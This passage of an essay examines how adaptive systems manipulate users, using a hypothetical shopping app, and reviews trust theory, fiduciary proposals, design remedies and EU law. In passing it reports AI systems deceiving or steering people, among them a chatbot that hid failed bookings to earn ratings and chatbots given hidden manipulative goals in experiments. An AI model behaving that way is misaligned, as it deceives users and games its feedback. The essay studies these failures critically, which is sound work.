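2. Designers and users often have competing interests.
3. Users can seldom see the influence, so they are unlikely to catch designers who misuse their power.
4. People who can gain by misusing power, and who expect to get away with it, are often tempted to do so.
5. Without strict controls, users therefore have little reason to trust these systems.

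For the fourth step, Susser quotes Glaucon in Plato's *Republic*, who says that if a man could make himself invisible and still never did wrong, onlookers would privately think him an idiot. Susser adds that large teams build these systems, so perhaps nobody feels responsible for the effects. This point fits the shopping company better, since none of its employees had to be tempted. Susser agrees with Goodin that those with power over the vulnerable have a duty to protect them, but doubts that designers will fulfil it unprompted.

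The evidence that designers have great power over users is mixed. Most experiments on tailored messages found small average effects, and Velez and colleagues' eight weeks of hidden persuasion hardly changed anyone's opinion. The argument's first step therefore looks exaggerated for a typical user. But the pressing message has a large effect on the 200 vulnerable users of the shopping app, and no user can easily tell whether she is one of them. The argument needs only the weaker claim that designers have considerable power over some people who do not know they are vulnerable.

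How much a business's interests conflict with its users' depends on how it makes money. A shop and its customer both gain when she buys a coat she needs, but their interests conflict when she buys one she will regret, because the shop is paid either way. A navigation app funded by subscriptions has much less to gain from misleading a driver. Susser's second step therefore has to be checked for each system, starting with the metric the system maximises.

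The influence is hard to detect for a user who sees only her own screen, but an auditor who can compare thousands of users may find it quickly. The third step is therefore a strong reason for outside verification, but a weaker reason to distrust a system that has passed that verification.

### Reputation and competition

A defender of the industry could reply that no guarantee is needed, because companies that abuse their customers lose them. Hardin (2004) notes that people in a small, close society cooperate partly to avoid sanctions from the group. Companies face similar sanctions when many customers notice the same fault. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people whose assistant secretly argued with them became less willing to keep using it.

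This discipline is weak when a company exploits only a few people. A vulnerable user of the shopping app averages 0.05 purchases per round with the plain reminder and 0.30 with the pressing message. If she would stay for 60 rounds with the reminder, the company can expect 3 purchases from her, the same number it can expect in 10 rounds with the pressing message. So even if the pressure eventually drives her away, the company sells more to her as long as she stays for over a sixth of the time she would have stayed with the reminder.

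She might also warn other people. But about 1,000 of the 9,800 ordinary users, who have seen nothing wrong, would have to leave to cancel out the 50 extra sales per round. These figures leave out refunds and bad publicity, either of which could change the result.

Competition has a similar weakness. A rival that does not target customers when they are tired earns less from them, and it cannot easily win them over with its restraint because they cannot see the difference. Reputation therefore works less well against the hidden faults that Susser's argument is about.

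### What a guarantee would do to trust

Susser's conclusion is puzzling because users would not need to trust a company if something guaranteed that it would behave well. Baier's later lecture *Trust* (1991) describes trust as an alternative to vigilance and threats. In her example, a wife relies on her husband's fidelity because she controls the money and has reliable spies, but she does not trust him.

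Susser could accept this, since a user who is safe from manipulation has little to complain about, whatever we call her attitude. But no set of controls covers every decision, so the company will always have some discretion over what to test next or how to word a message, and users have to trust it with those decisions.

Susser also wants the law to require systems that "beyond any doubt" advance users' interests. Hardly any system could meet that standard, because even a plain reminder will sometimes lead to a purchase that someone regrets. A more moderate and better supported conclusion is that the more power a company has over its users, and the more it gains from misusing that power, the stronger the evidence of good conduct should be before users trust it.

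### Calibrated and warranted trust

*Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) explains that John Lee and Katrina See proposed calling trust in an automatic system calibrated when it matches the system's true trustworthiness. Operators get no help from a system they trust too little, and they stop checking one they trust too much. The crew of one passenger ship relied complacently on automatic navigation for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground at a cost of over $7 million.

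Lee and See identified three bases for trust in a system: how well it performs, how it works and what purpose its designers had. Performance matters most to a ship's crew, because they want the same thing as the designers of the navigation system. Purpose matters more in a shop, where an app can be excellent at something its users do not want. Years of punctual deliveries are good evidence that the next delivery will be on time, but they are not good evidence of why an offer was sent at midnight.

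An average can also be misleading. The shopping app treats 98 percent of its 10,000 users acceptably. If everyone's trust matched that figure, 9,800 users would trust the app slightly too little and 200 far too much.

Trust can also match a system's trustworthiness by luck. Alon Jacovi and colleagues, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), call trust in an AI system warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts an honest app because she likes its friendly design. The app deserves her trust, but the trust is unwarranted, because she would trust a dishonest app with the same design. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by making the system less trustworthy, changing nothing else, and seeing whether people trust it less.

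According to Jacovi and colleagues, warranted trust can come from understanding how a system reasons and finding that it reasons well, or from sound evidence of how it behaves, such as expert tests. Few shoppers can follow a model that weighs dozens of facts about them, so they mostly depend on other people's tests, which can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who deserves it. If a user trusted the system because of a careful audit that happened to miss the 200 vulnerable people, that trust was justified but not well-grounded.

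### Why feeling trust is weak evidence

If people buy more from a system they trust, or rate it more highly, a system that learns from purchases or ratings will favour whatever makes them trust it. It can gain trust by becoming more reliable, but sounding more reliable may be easier. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) warn that training on human feedback can produce answers that reassure people without being well founded. They add that real improvements in accuracy can make matters worse if users stop checking.

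Software can also learn to win people's trust in order to exploit it, as the program in Dezfouli and colleagues' investment game did. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to get better ratings by hiding failed bookings.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, came close to running the test that Jacovi and colleagues' definition suggests. More than 200 people made decisions with an AI system that explained its answers. Some answers were correct and had ordinary explanations, while others were wrong and had persuasive explanations written by a language model. Participants reported nearly the same trust in both, and most based their trust on the explanation rather than the underlying facts.

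The wrong answers were most convincing when their explanations resembled an expert's. They misled people more easily on harder questions and in factual fields such as medicine and business. Younger participants, those with less formal education and those who already trusted AI were the most susceptible. Catching repeated errors gradually reduced people's trust, but a run of good answers restored it.

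The experiment shows that people's trust can stay almost the same when the answers go from right to wrong, as one would expect of unwarranted trust. Because the researchers set out to mislead, it does not show how often ordinary products mislead people.

A user's trust in an assistant is weak evidence that the assistant is honest. Suppose that 90 percent of people would trust an honest assistant and 80 percent would trust a manipulative one. The second figure is close to the share of people who found the manipulative assistants helpful in Sabour and colleagues' experiment. Someone who considers the two kinds equally likely, and then meets a user who trusts her assistant, should raise the probability that it is honest only from 50 to 53 percent. Asking more users will not help much unless we know exactly what share of users would trust each kind.

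Distrust can be more informative, particularly when a user can point to what caused it. But it does not prove that a system is untrustworthy, since people also distrust honest systems that tell them unwelcome things.

### Information fiduciaries

Patients and legal clients are in a similar position, because they cannot easily judge the people who advise them. The law therefore makes doctors and lawyers fiduciaries, who must put their patients' and clients' interests ahead of their own. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed that companies such as Facebook and Google should be "information fiduciaries" with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users.

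Balkin argues that users depend on these companies, reveal a great deal to them and cannot see what they do with the information, while the companies encourage users to trust them. He would not hold a social network to everything the law expects of a doctor, and would let it make money from advertising. But he would not let it win users' confidence and then use it against them, as a con artist does.

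In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose that companies should not process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Covering design is important because the shopping app could exploit tired users without revealing their data to anyone.

A group of Democratic senators soon drew on the idea for a bill, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appeared to endorse the idea, according to the Open Markets Institute's *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won’t Fix Platform Monopolies*.

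Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that a company can be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders. If a company makes its money by watching people and holding their attention, serving users' interests could mean giving up much of its profit. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, agrees that supporters of the information fiduciary proposal are vague about how to reconcile the two duties.

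Khan and Pozen also fear that the proposal would make people complacent about the power of large platforms. Lawmakers who had declared Facebook a fiduciary might feel less need to limit its size or change how it makes money.

Balkin answers the first objection by arguing that directors may pursue profit only within the law, which would include a duty to users. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) makes a similar argument and points out that fiduciaries in other industries also have shareholders and interests of their own. Asset managers, for example, owe duties to their clients while trying to make money for their owners.

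This refutes the claim that the two duties are legally incompatible. Safety rules also cost shareholders money, but directors do not wrong shareholders by obeying those rules. The commercial conflict is harder to remove. Clients pay an asset manager to serve them loyally, whereas advertisers pay for a social network and may want something its users do not. If courts enforced the duty of loyalty strictly, they might have to forbid much of the network's business. To avoid that, they might interpret the duty so narrowly that little would change.

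Khan and Pozen worry that lawmakers might become complacent after imposing fiduciary duties, the easier measure. Balkin replies that these duties can exist alongside competition law and other regulation. He is right, but legal argument cannot settle what lawmakers would do after passing the easier measure.

Nobody expects a shopping app to be as loyal as a lawyer, since a shop is allowed to praise its goods and sell them at a profit. A sensible duty for shops would be narrower, such as not using what they know about a customer's weaknesses to sell her things she is likely to regret. Even that duty would give her little reason to trust the shop if nobody could tell when the shop had broken it.

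### Five conditions to check

A judge who cannot rely on users' feelings or the company's assurances can check five conditions.

**Compatible incentives.** The system should not earn more reward when its users lose out. Anyone deciding whether to trust the system should check what the engineers actually reward and whether anyone's pay depends on the same measure.

**Disclosed aims.** Users should know the system's aims and what it uses to achieve them. Baier argues that a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about this reliance. Professional pride usually survives such knowledge, but ignorance and gullibility do not. The shop could tell a customer that it writes to her at midnight because she buys more when she is tired. If the message would then stop working, the shop has been relying on her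 ignorance. Baier allows exceptions, since people can reasonably trust a security service that keeps secrets from them. A shop may similarly need to hide how it detects fraud.

An auditor independent of the company should be able to examine its records and compare groups of users, including the most vulnerable. The audit should be repeated because the system keeps learning.

Users should be able to find out why they received a message, have a person review their complaint, and refuse such messages without losing the service. These options cannot replace an audit, because people rarely complain about influence they have not noticed.

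The company should expect to lose more by exploiting people than it gains. Suppose the shop makes $10 on each sale and sends one round of messages a week. The 50 extra sales from each round are then worth $26,000 a year. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone will discover the practice, the penalty must exceed $520,000 to make it unprofitable on average. Better verification allows a much smaller penalty. If an annual audit raises the chance of discovery to 95 percent, about $27,400 is enough.

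A company that behaves well only because it fears a penalty is not trustworthy in Baier's sense. But the penalty gives the company a reason to find out what its algorithm has learned, and users can rely on that incentive even if they cannot count on the company's goodwill.

Suppose the shopping company publishes a general privacy policy, gives refunds for returned goods and has never had an outside audit.

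| Condition | What the judge finds | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible incentives | The app counts a regretted purchase as a success | No |
| Disclosed aims | The policy mentions "personalised messages", but not why some arrive at midnight | No |
| Outside verification | Only employees have seen the records | No |
| A way to contest | Users can return goods, but cannot find out why they received a message or refuse only the pressing ones | Partly |
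| A cost for betrayal | Refunds cancel some sales, but most people who regret a purchase keep it | Barely |

Users may still have good reason to rely on this company to deliver what they order, but they don't have good reason to trust it to choose when and how to press them to buy. This applies even to a night worker who welcomes the late prompt, because the app would send her the same message if she were likely to regret the purchase.

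## Changing the design so that the system manipulates less

The shopping company could earn more trust by deleting the pressing message. But its staff would first have to realise that the message was the problem, and the developer of a chatbot that writes its own messages has no fixed message to delete. Designers therefore need remedies that work on the system itself. They can change the data it holds, the reward it maximises, how it learns and its interface. They can also try to make users harder to manipulate.

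Each remedy affects the 50 extra sales that the app makes per round by sending 200 vulnerable users the pressing message instead of the reminder. Suppose, as in the audit example, that these users regret 60 percent of their purchases after the pressing message and 20 percent after the reminder. They then regret 36 of 60 purchases with the pressing message and 2 of 10 with the reminder. A remedy that removes all 50 extra sales therefore prevents 34 purchases that users would regret, but also 16 that they would be content with.

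### Withholding data

An app cannot single out tired people if it has no data that correlate with tiredness. Without data on when users are active and how each has responded in the past, the shopping app would treat everyone alike, drop the pressing message and lose the 50 extra sales.

A rule against recording sensitive states also has to cover the signals that reveal them, because the app never recorded that anyone was tired. Removing only some of these signals can expose more people. Suppose the company deletes the records of past responses but keeps the hour. The app then sends the pressing message to all 1,000 users who are active after midnight, 150 of whom are vulnerable. The extra sales fall from 50 to about 20, and 50 vulnerable users now get only the reminder, but 850 other people start getting the pressing message at night. After each deletion, the company has to check what the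 app can still infer.

How much withholding data protects users depends on how much the system gains from the data. Withholding information about users would hardly have weakened Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots, but withholding body data might have made more difference in Wei and colleagues' small headset experiment.

### Rewarding what users say they want

A designer can also leave the data alone and change what the system maximises. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, examined how closely Twitter's ranking by engagement matched what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

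The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked the selected tweets very slightly more overall, but among political tweets they preferred the latest ones.

The researchers then built a third feed from roughly the same tweets, about 20 per person. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's own feed. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so asking people what they want may give them a calmer but more one-sided feed. When Milli and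 colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, they greatly reduced the hostility without making the feed more one-sided.

Nobody used this feed. The researchers assembled it afterwards from a small pool, about half of which came from the engagement algorithm, so the result does not show how people would behave with such a feed or how it would affect them over months.

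Researchers have since re-ranked feeds while people were using them. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool that lets users reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness, and a trial that re-ranked feeds to reduce partisan animosity. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment that tested whether people could distinguish their usual Twitter/X feed from one reordered by a single value. It concludes that the reordering works and can noticeably change the experience of using the feed. Users need at least a noticeable effect to have a real say in the feed's goal, but this effect is not evidence that the reordered feed manipulates them less.

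Platforms also rarely learn what users want, because few people answer surveys or press a button such as "Do not recommend". Similarly, shops find out late, and only from some customers, which purchases people regret.

Suppose the shopping company solves that problem and rewards the app only for purchases that users still endorse a month later. With the figures above, this reform changes nothing. The pressing message leads to 12 endorsed purchases per 100 vulnerable users and the reminder to only 4, so the app keeps sending the pressing message. The reward has to subtract something for regret:

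score = endorsed purchases − c × regretted purchases

Let c be the penalty for each regretted purchase. Per 100 vulnerable users, the pressing message scores 12 − 18c and the reminder scores 4 − c, so the reminder scores higher once c exceeds 8/17, or about 0.47. If c is 1, the scores are −6 and 3, and the app stops pressing these users.

Unlike deleting data, this remedy lets the app keep sending late messages to night workers who welcome them. But it needs the records that deletion would remove. It also rewards the app for raising endorsement by any means, much as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because goodbyes earned hearts.

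### Penalising or ignoring changes in the user

Designers can train a system to limit unwanted changes in what people want. Carroll and colleagues did this in 2022 with a simulated recommender, which gave up some engagement to reduce such changes. They first trained a model on records of what users had been offered and what they chose. The model estimated each user's preferences and predicted how these would develop under an unreleased recommender. They then used the model to train the new recommender, with a score that combined engagement with the two checks on unwanted change.

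On this combined score, a recommender trained using the model without the penalty scored 3.36, and one trained with the penalty scored 15.52. The model overestimated the first score, at 7.17, but still ranked the two correctly. A company could therefore identify the worse design before releasing it, even with an imperfect model.

The method assumes that the designer knows how preferences lead to choices and has records from a variety of past recommenders. The designer must also decide which changes in preference are safe. No list of safe changes is complete, so the penalty will also discourage some harmless ones, such as a growing love of long novels. The penalty would do little about the shopping app's 50 extra sales, because they come from a weak moment rather than a lasting change in what people want.

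Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the system's incentive to influence the user. They call part of a situation, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do damage by deliberately interfering with it. They reward the system for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part.

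Let a be the action, a₀ a harmless default, and Z(a) the delicate state that follows from a. An ordinary system and a path-specific one score the same action differently:

ordinary score = expected reward from a, given Z(a)

path-specific score = expected reward from a, given Z(a₀)

In one example, a simulated agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the long path leads to a reward of only 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

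In the shopping app, the delicate state could be the user's feeling of being hurried, and the default could be the reminder. The app would then score the pressing message by how well it would sell to someone who did not feel hurried. If vulnerable users who did not feel hurried responded like ordinary users, the message's score would fall from 0.30 to 0.03, below the reminder's 0.05, and the extra sales would disappear.

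But if the person falls into the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path. It has no reason to create the opportunity, but it will use one it finds. The shopping app does not make people tired either. If the message works because tired people weigh any offer badly, without first making them feel hurried, a path-specific objective would leave all 50 extra sales in place.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method has other requirements. The designer needs a correct diagram of causes and some way to observe the delicate state, which is hard when that state is a belief or a mood. Experiments alone cannot establish the relevant effects over more than one round, so the designer has to simulate them. Someone must also make the moral decision about what counts as delicate. The delicate state also has to be stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to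 do harm. In their simulation of a content recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. But even a system that recommended content at random, and so had no incentive to change users, caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues recommend targeting the process of manipulation in chatbots, for instance by prompting a model to recognise manipulative text. They left implementation to later work, and the failures Williams and colleagues had with filters and safety training are a reason for caution.

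### Visible design, pauses and switches

Susser proposes that designers sometimes give up the smooth experience they usually aim for and let users see how the system is influencing them. Designers call this "seamful" design, as opposed to seamless design. The late-night message, for example, might end with "You are getting this now because you have bought after late messages before."

Susser does not expect this to be enough, and also wants companies to disclose what their systems are for and how they achieve it. He argues for the proposal but does not test it, and it would make the app less convenient. Labels can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four participants noticed that they were being steered towards sponsored products. Labelling the products "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce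 the effect.

A pause works even for people who ignore explanations. When an order follows a pressing message sent late at night, the shop could hold it until the customer confirms it in the morning. If everyone who would have regretted the purchase cancels, the vulnerable users' orders fall from 60 to 24, which leaves 14 extra sales. The app would still press tired people, because 24 confirmed orders are more than the reminder brings in. The pause would therefore prevent much of the outcome harm but none of the process harm.

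The company can also give users a switch that turns adaptation off. At the time of Milli and colleagues' study, Twitter users could switch to a feed that showed the latest tweets first. People use such controls when someone guides them through the settings, as Allcott and colleagues found with time limits. If half of the vulnerable users turned adaptation off, the company would still make 25 extra sales, all to the other half. It could avoid these sales by leaving adaptation off until a user asks for it.

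### Warnings during a conversation

Two experiments in 2026 tested tools that warn people while a chatbot is trying to steer them. In the first, Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 American adults plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten fixed points, the chatbot flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed to have had human experiences, brought up a topic the user hadn't asked about or gave harmful advice. A separate AI model read each exchange, and in two of the five groups an animated dog barked when that model detected a problem.

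The 30 people in one of these groups could dismiss the warning, while those in the other had to write a reply before continuing. Two more groups read a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand, and one of them also wrote an example. The last group had no help. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative.

| Help given | Manipulative messages flagged | Decisions that followed the chatbot's steer |
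|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. Half of the people without help chose a hotel that was more expensive and rated lower than the alternative, compared with 13 percent of those who got this warning. Requiring a reply, which in effect forced a pause, had no clear benefit, but the groups were so small that a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

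No form of help significantly increased how often participants noticed manipulation. Four in five never flagged a manipulative message, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much manipulation they reported afterwards. The choices had no real consequences. The measure also covers only decisions that followed manipulative messages, so it cannot rule out that the warnings put people off good advice too. False alarms were common, at about four per person.

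The second experiment was larger and measured beliefs. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) had 488 American adults seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the DISARM interface labelled each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open an explanation of the tactic and the goal it might serve, or a summary of the whole conversation.

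People without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view on a 100-point scale, while those with it moved 3.3 points. People with the interface also rated the advice as more biased and trusted the chatbot's intentions much less. Their intention to act on the advice fell too, but by less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics, intentions or reliability. The experiment did not test what people did afterwards.

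Noticing manipulation and resisting it did not always go together. In the AI Watchdog experiment, participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more often than any other tactic, yet they went along with this tactic 73 percent of the time. The dismissible warning changed decisions without making people better at spotting manipulation. With DISARM, people were more aware of the bias and less influenced by it, but 40 percent of their messages still continued the conversation without pushing back, and fewer than one in 20 challenged the chatbot's motives. A company that tests a warning should therefore measure what people decide as well as what they notice.

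DISARM would be hard to use on a chatbot whose developer did not cooperate, because its labels came from the plan in which the chatbot recorded its tactic before writing each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately, and an AI model's labels matched theirs barely better than chance. AI Watchdog does work from the text, but it has to read every message, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that it could identify which users are easiest to steer. They want such tools to run on the user's own device, so that protecting users does not create another list of vulnerable people.

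### Training users

Some researchers would rather give people skills that they can take from one service to the next. Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020), in *Citizens Versus the Internet*, call such measures boosts. Unlike a nudge, a boost improves the person's own abilities. They describe four tools:

- Self-nudging means rearranging one's own digital surroundings, for example by silencing a shop's notifications at night.
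- Deliberate ignorance means choosing not to look at some information.
- Simple decision aids are rules for judging what one finds online.
- Inoculation prepares people for manipulative tactics before they meet them.

Kozyreva and colleagues prefer boosts because they leave the decision to the user and may still work after the technology has changed. The evidence for inoculation is mixed. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a review of 33 experiments found that it helps people tell reliable information from unreliable information. But in five other studies, people who had learned to recognise emotional manipulation were no better at judging what was true unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. The briefings in the AI Watchdog experiment were a form of inoculation, and their effect on decisions could have been due to chance.

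In *Systemic Digital Exploitation and Counteractive Persuasive Technologies*, Kronhardt and Gerken (2026) suggest that harmful designs exploit a gap between what people know about a risk and what they do in the moment. They propose tools that interrupt automatic behaviour, building on earlier projects that include a game about deceptive designs. They present this as a hypothesis and offer no new data. If they are right, training will help least with late-night messages, which arrive when people are too tired to use what they have learned. Self-nudging is more promising, because a user can silence the app at noon, before they are tired.

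The main objection to training is that it makes users responsible for a problem the company created. Kozyreva and colleagues concede that the data and resources remain with commercial players, which is partly why they want to strengthen users. Smith and colleagues argue that users should not have to keep defending themselves, and that a chatbot should drop its hidden goal when someone objects. Also, if some users learn to resist the pressing message, an adaptive app will record that they no longer buy and concentrate on those who still do.

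### What the remedies cost the shopping company

The table compares the remedies in the shopping app. The figure for warnings is based on an assumed one-quarter reduction in purchases after the pressing message, in line with the effect of the dismissable warning in AI Watchdog. No comparable figure exists for training.

| Remedy | Extra sales left | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all data that distinguish users | 0 | The company, and customers who wanted the 16 purchases |
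| Delete past responses but keep the hour | About 20 | 850 more users, who now get the pressing message |
| Reward only endorsed purchases | 50 | Vulnerable users, as before |
| Also subtract regretted purchases | 0 | The company, which must also find out what people regret |
| Path-specific objective | 0 or 50, depending on how the message works | The company, which must model its users' states of mind |
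| Hold late orders until morning | 14 | The company, and customers who have to wait and confirm |
| A switch that half of the vulnerable users turn off | 25 | Vulnerable users who leave it on |
| Warnings | 35 | Users, who have to read and heed them |

This company's best choice is probably to subtract regretted purchases from the reward, because that deals with the cause and still lets the app send late messages to people who like them. Until the company has enough customer answers to do this, it can stop sending pressing messages at night, which requires no new data. It should then repeat the audit, since the app may find another message or hour that works on the same people.

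## Applying the law

The law may force the shopping company to change its app. In both the European Union and the United States, a false statement is the easiest case to prove. If the offer does not end at midnight, "before it is too late" breaks rules much older than adaptive systems. If it does, an authority has to show how the message affected the people who received it, and the laws differ in what counts as proof.

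### EU consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers almost everything a trader does to promote or sell something to consumers. An authority would normally take its tests in this order:

1. Is the practice on the directive's blacklist? If so, it is unfair in all circumstances, and nobody has to prove that it affected anyone. The list includes falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time, in order to get an immediate decision.
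2. Is it misleading? The authority must show that a false statement or a missing fact is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
3. Is it aggressive? This requires harassment, coercion or undue influence that is likely to impair the consumer's freedom of choice significantly and so change the decision. Undue influence means using a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits someone's ability to make an informed decision.
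4. Does it fail the general test? The practice must fall short of the care and honesty expected of a professional trader, and it must be likely to distort consumers' behaviour materially. It does so if it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and thereby changes what they decide.

The average consumer in these tests is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may still impair this consumer's decisions. When a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the court considers the average member of that group instead.

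The company could therefore lose the case because of how its shopping app targets users. If the company sent the pressing message to all 10,000 users, an authority would struggle to show any distortion, because ordinary users buy less often after that message than after the reminder. But the app sends the message to 200 people who buy six times as often when they get it. The company cannot reply that most consumers would have ignored the message, because most consumers never received it. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, which does not bind the courts, a court may even take the perspective of a single person if the practice is highly personalised.

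Less accurate targeting is harder to challenge. Suppose the app sends the message to all 1,000 users who are active after midnight, of whom only 150 are vulnerable. The average member of the group is then not vulnerable, so the authority has to use Article 5(3), the directive's special rule for vulnerable consumers. It requires that the practice be likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group, that the group be particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and that the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect.

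Tiredness is not on that list, although the 2021 guidance treats the list as open and recognises that vulnerability can depend on the situation. Whether the company could foresee what the app would do is also open to dispute as long as nobody there has looked at what it learned. An audit would settle this, since a company that has read the results can foresee the same thing happening again.

An impaired ability to make an informed decision is probably the hardest element to prove. An auditor's random comparison can show that a late-night message changed what people bought. But if the message truthfully says that the price goes up at midnight, the company will say that its customers had all the information they needed. The authority then has to argue that an exhausted person cannot use that information properly, which requires evidence that the same message sells much less at noon.

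### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) looks better suited to the problem. It prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. An authority does not have to prove financial loss.

Article 25 does not cover the shopping app, for two reasons. First, it applies only to online platforms, which are services that store information for their users and make it public, such as social networks or marketplaces where other traders sell. A shop that sells only its own goods is not an online platform. Second, even if the company ran a marketplace, Article 25(2) excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already covers. The directive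 covers nearly every attempt to sell something to a consumer.

Article 25 has more force where nobody is selling anything to the user. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA. One was the deceptive design of its blue checkmark. Anyone could buy the checkmark, but users might take it as proof that X had verified who was behind an account.

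The European Commission's cases on addictive design rest mainly on other articles, which require platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos, and the Commission made that promise binding. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the act. It said TikTok had paid too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and suggested screen-time breaks and changes to the recommender. The finding is not final, and TikTok can contest it.

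The pressure grew during the year. South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026) lists the same four features. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the European Commission again criticised TikTok's recommender in early November. None of this applies to a shop with 10,000 users, however addictive its messages are.

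### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans two kinds of manipulation outright, and the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. To prove a breach of Article 5(1)(a), an authority must show that:

1. someone supplied or used an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
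3. people therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
4. this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Article 5(1)(b) concerns systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. The maximum fine for breaching either ban is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the act left the wording of both bans unchanged.

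The company might begin by denying that its app is an AI system, but this argument would probably fail. The European Commission's guidelines on that definition exclude simple tools that only predict an average, and the most basic version of the app keeps a running average of sales. But the app also experiments, learns from the results and chooses what to send, and the guidelines list reinforcement learning among the techniques that make a system AI.

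The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices largely rule out what seems a better defence, that the company did not act "purposefully" because nobody there set out to manipulate anyone. The guidelines cover systems that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, for instance because the techniques earned better feedback from users. Under the act's preamble, the harm need not be intended either. On this point the law is closer to the view of Pepp and colleagues than to that of the philosophers who require intent.

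Article 5(1)(b) does not easily cover the tired shopper. The guidelines interpret a social or economic situation to include poverty and some temporary circumstances, such as being deep in debt. They exclude states that anyone may experience, such as loneliness, but note that Article 5(1)(a) may cover the exploitation of those states. Ordinary tiredness is presumably excluded too. An app that had learned to pressure people in debt would be much more likely to breach Article 5(1)(b).

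Of the law's requirements, significant harm is the one the shopping app is least likely to meet. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its significance depends on its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it accumulates and whether it can be reversed. The pressing message causes 34 more regretted purchases per round than the reminder. With one round a week, that is about nine a year for each of the 200 vulnerable users. If each purchase costs $40, a user loses about $350 a year on purchases she regrets, minus any refunds. Most courts would probably not call this significant for someone with a good income, but they might for someone who could not pay her rent. A few users may also lose much more than the average because they buy every week.

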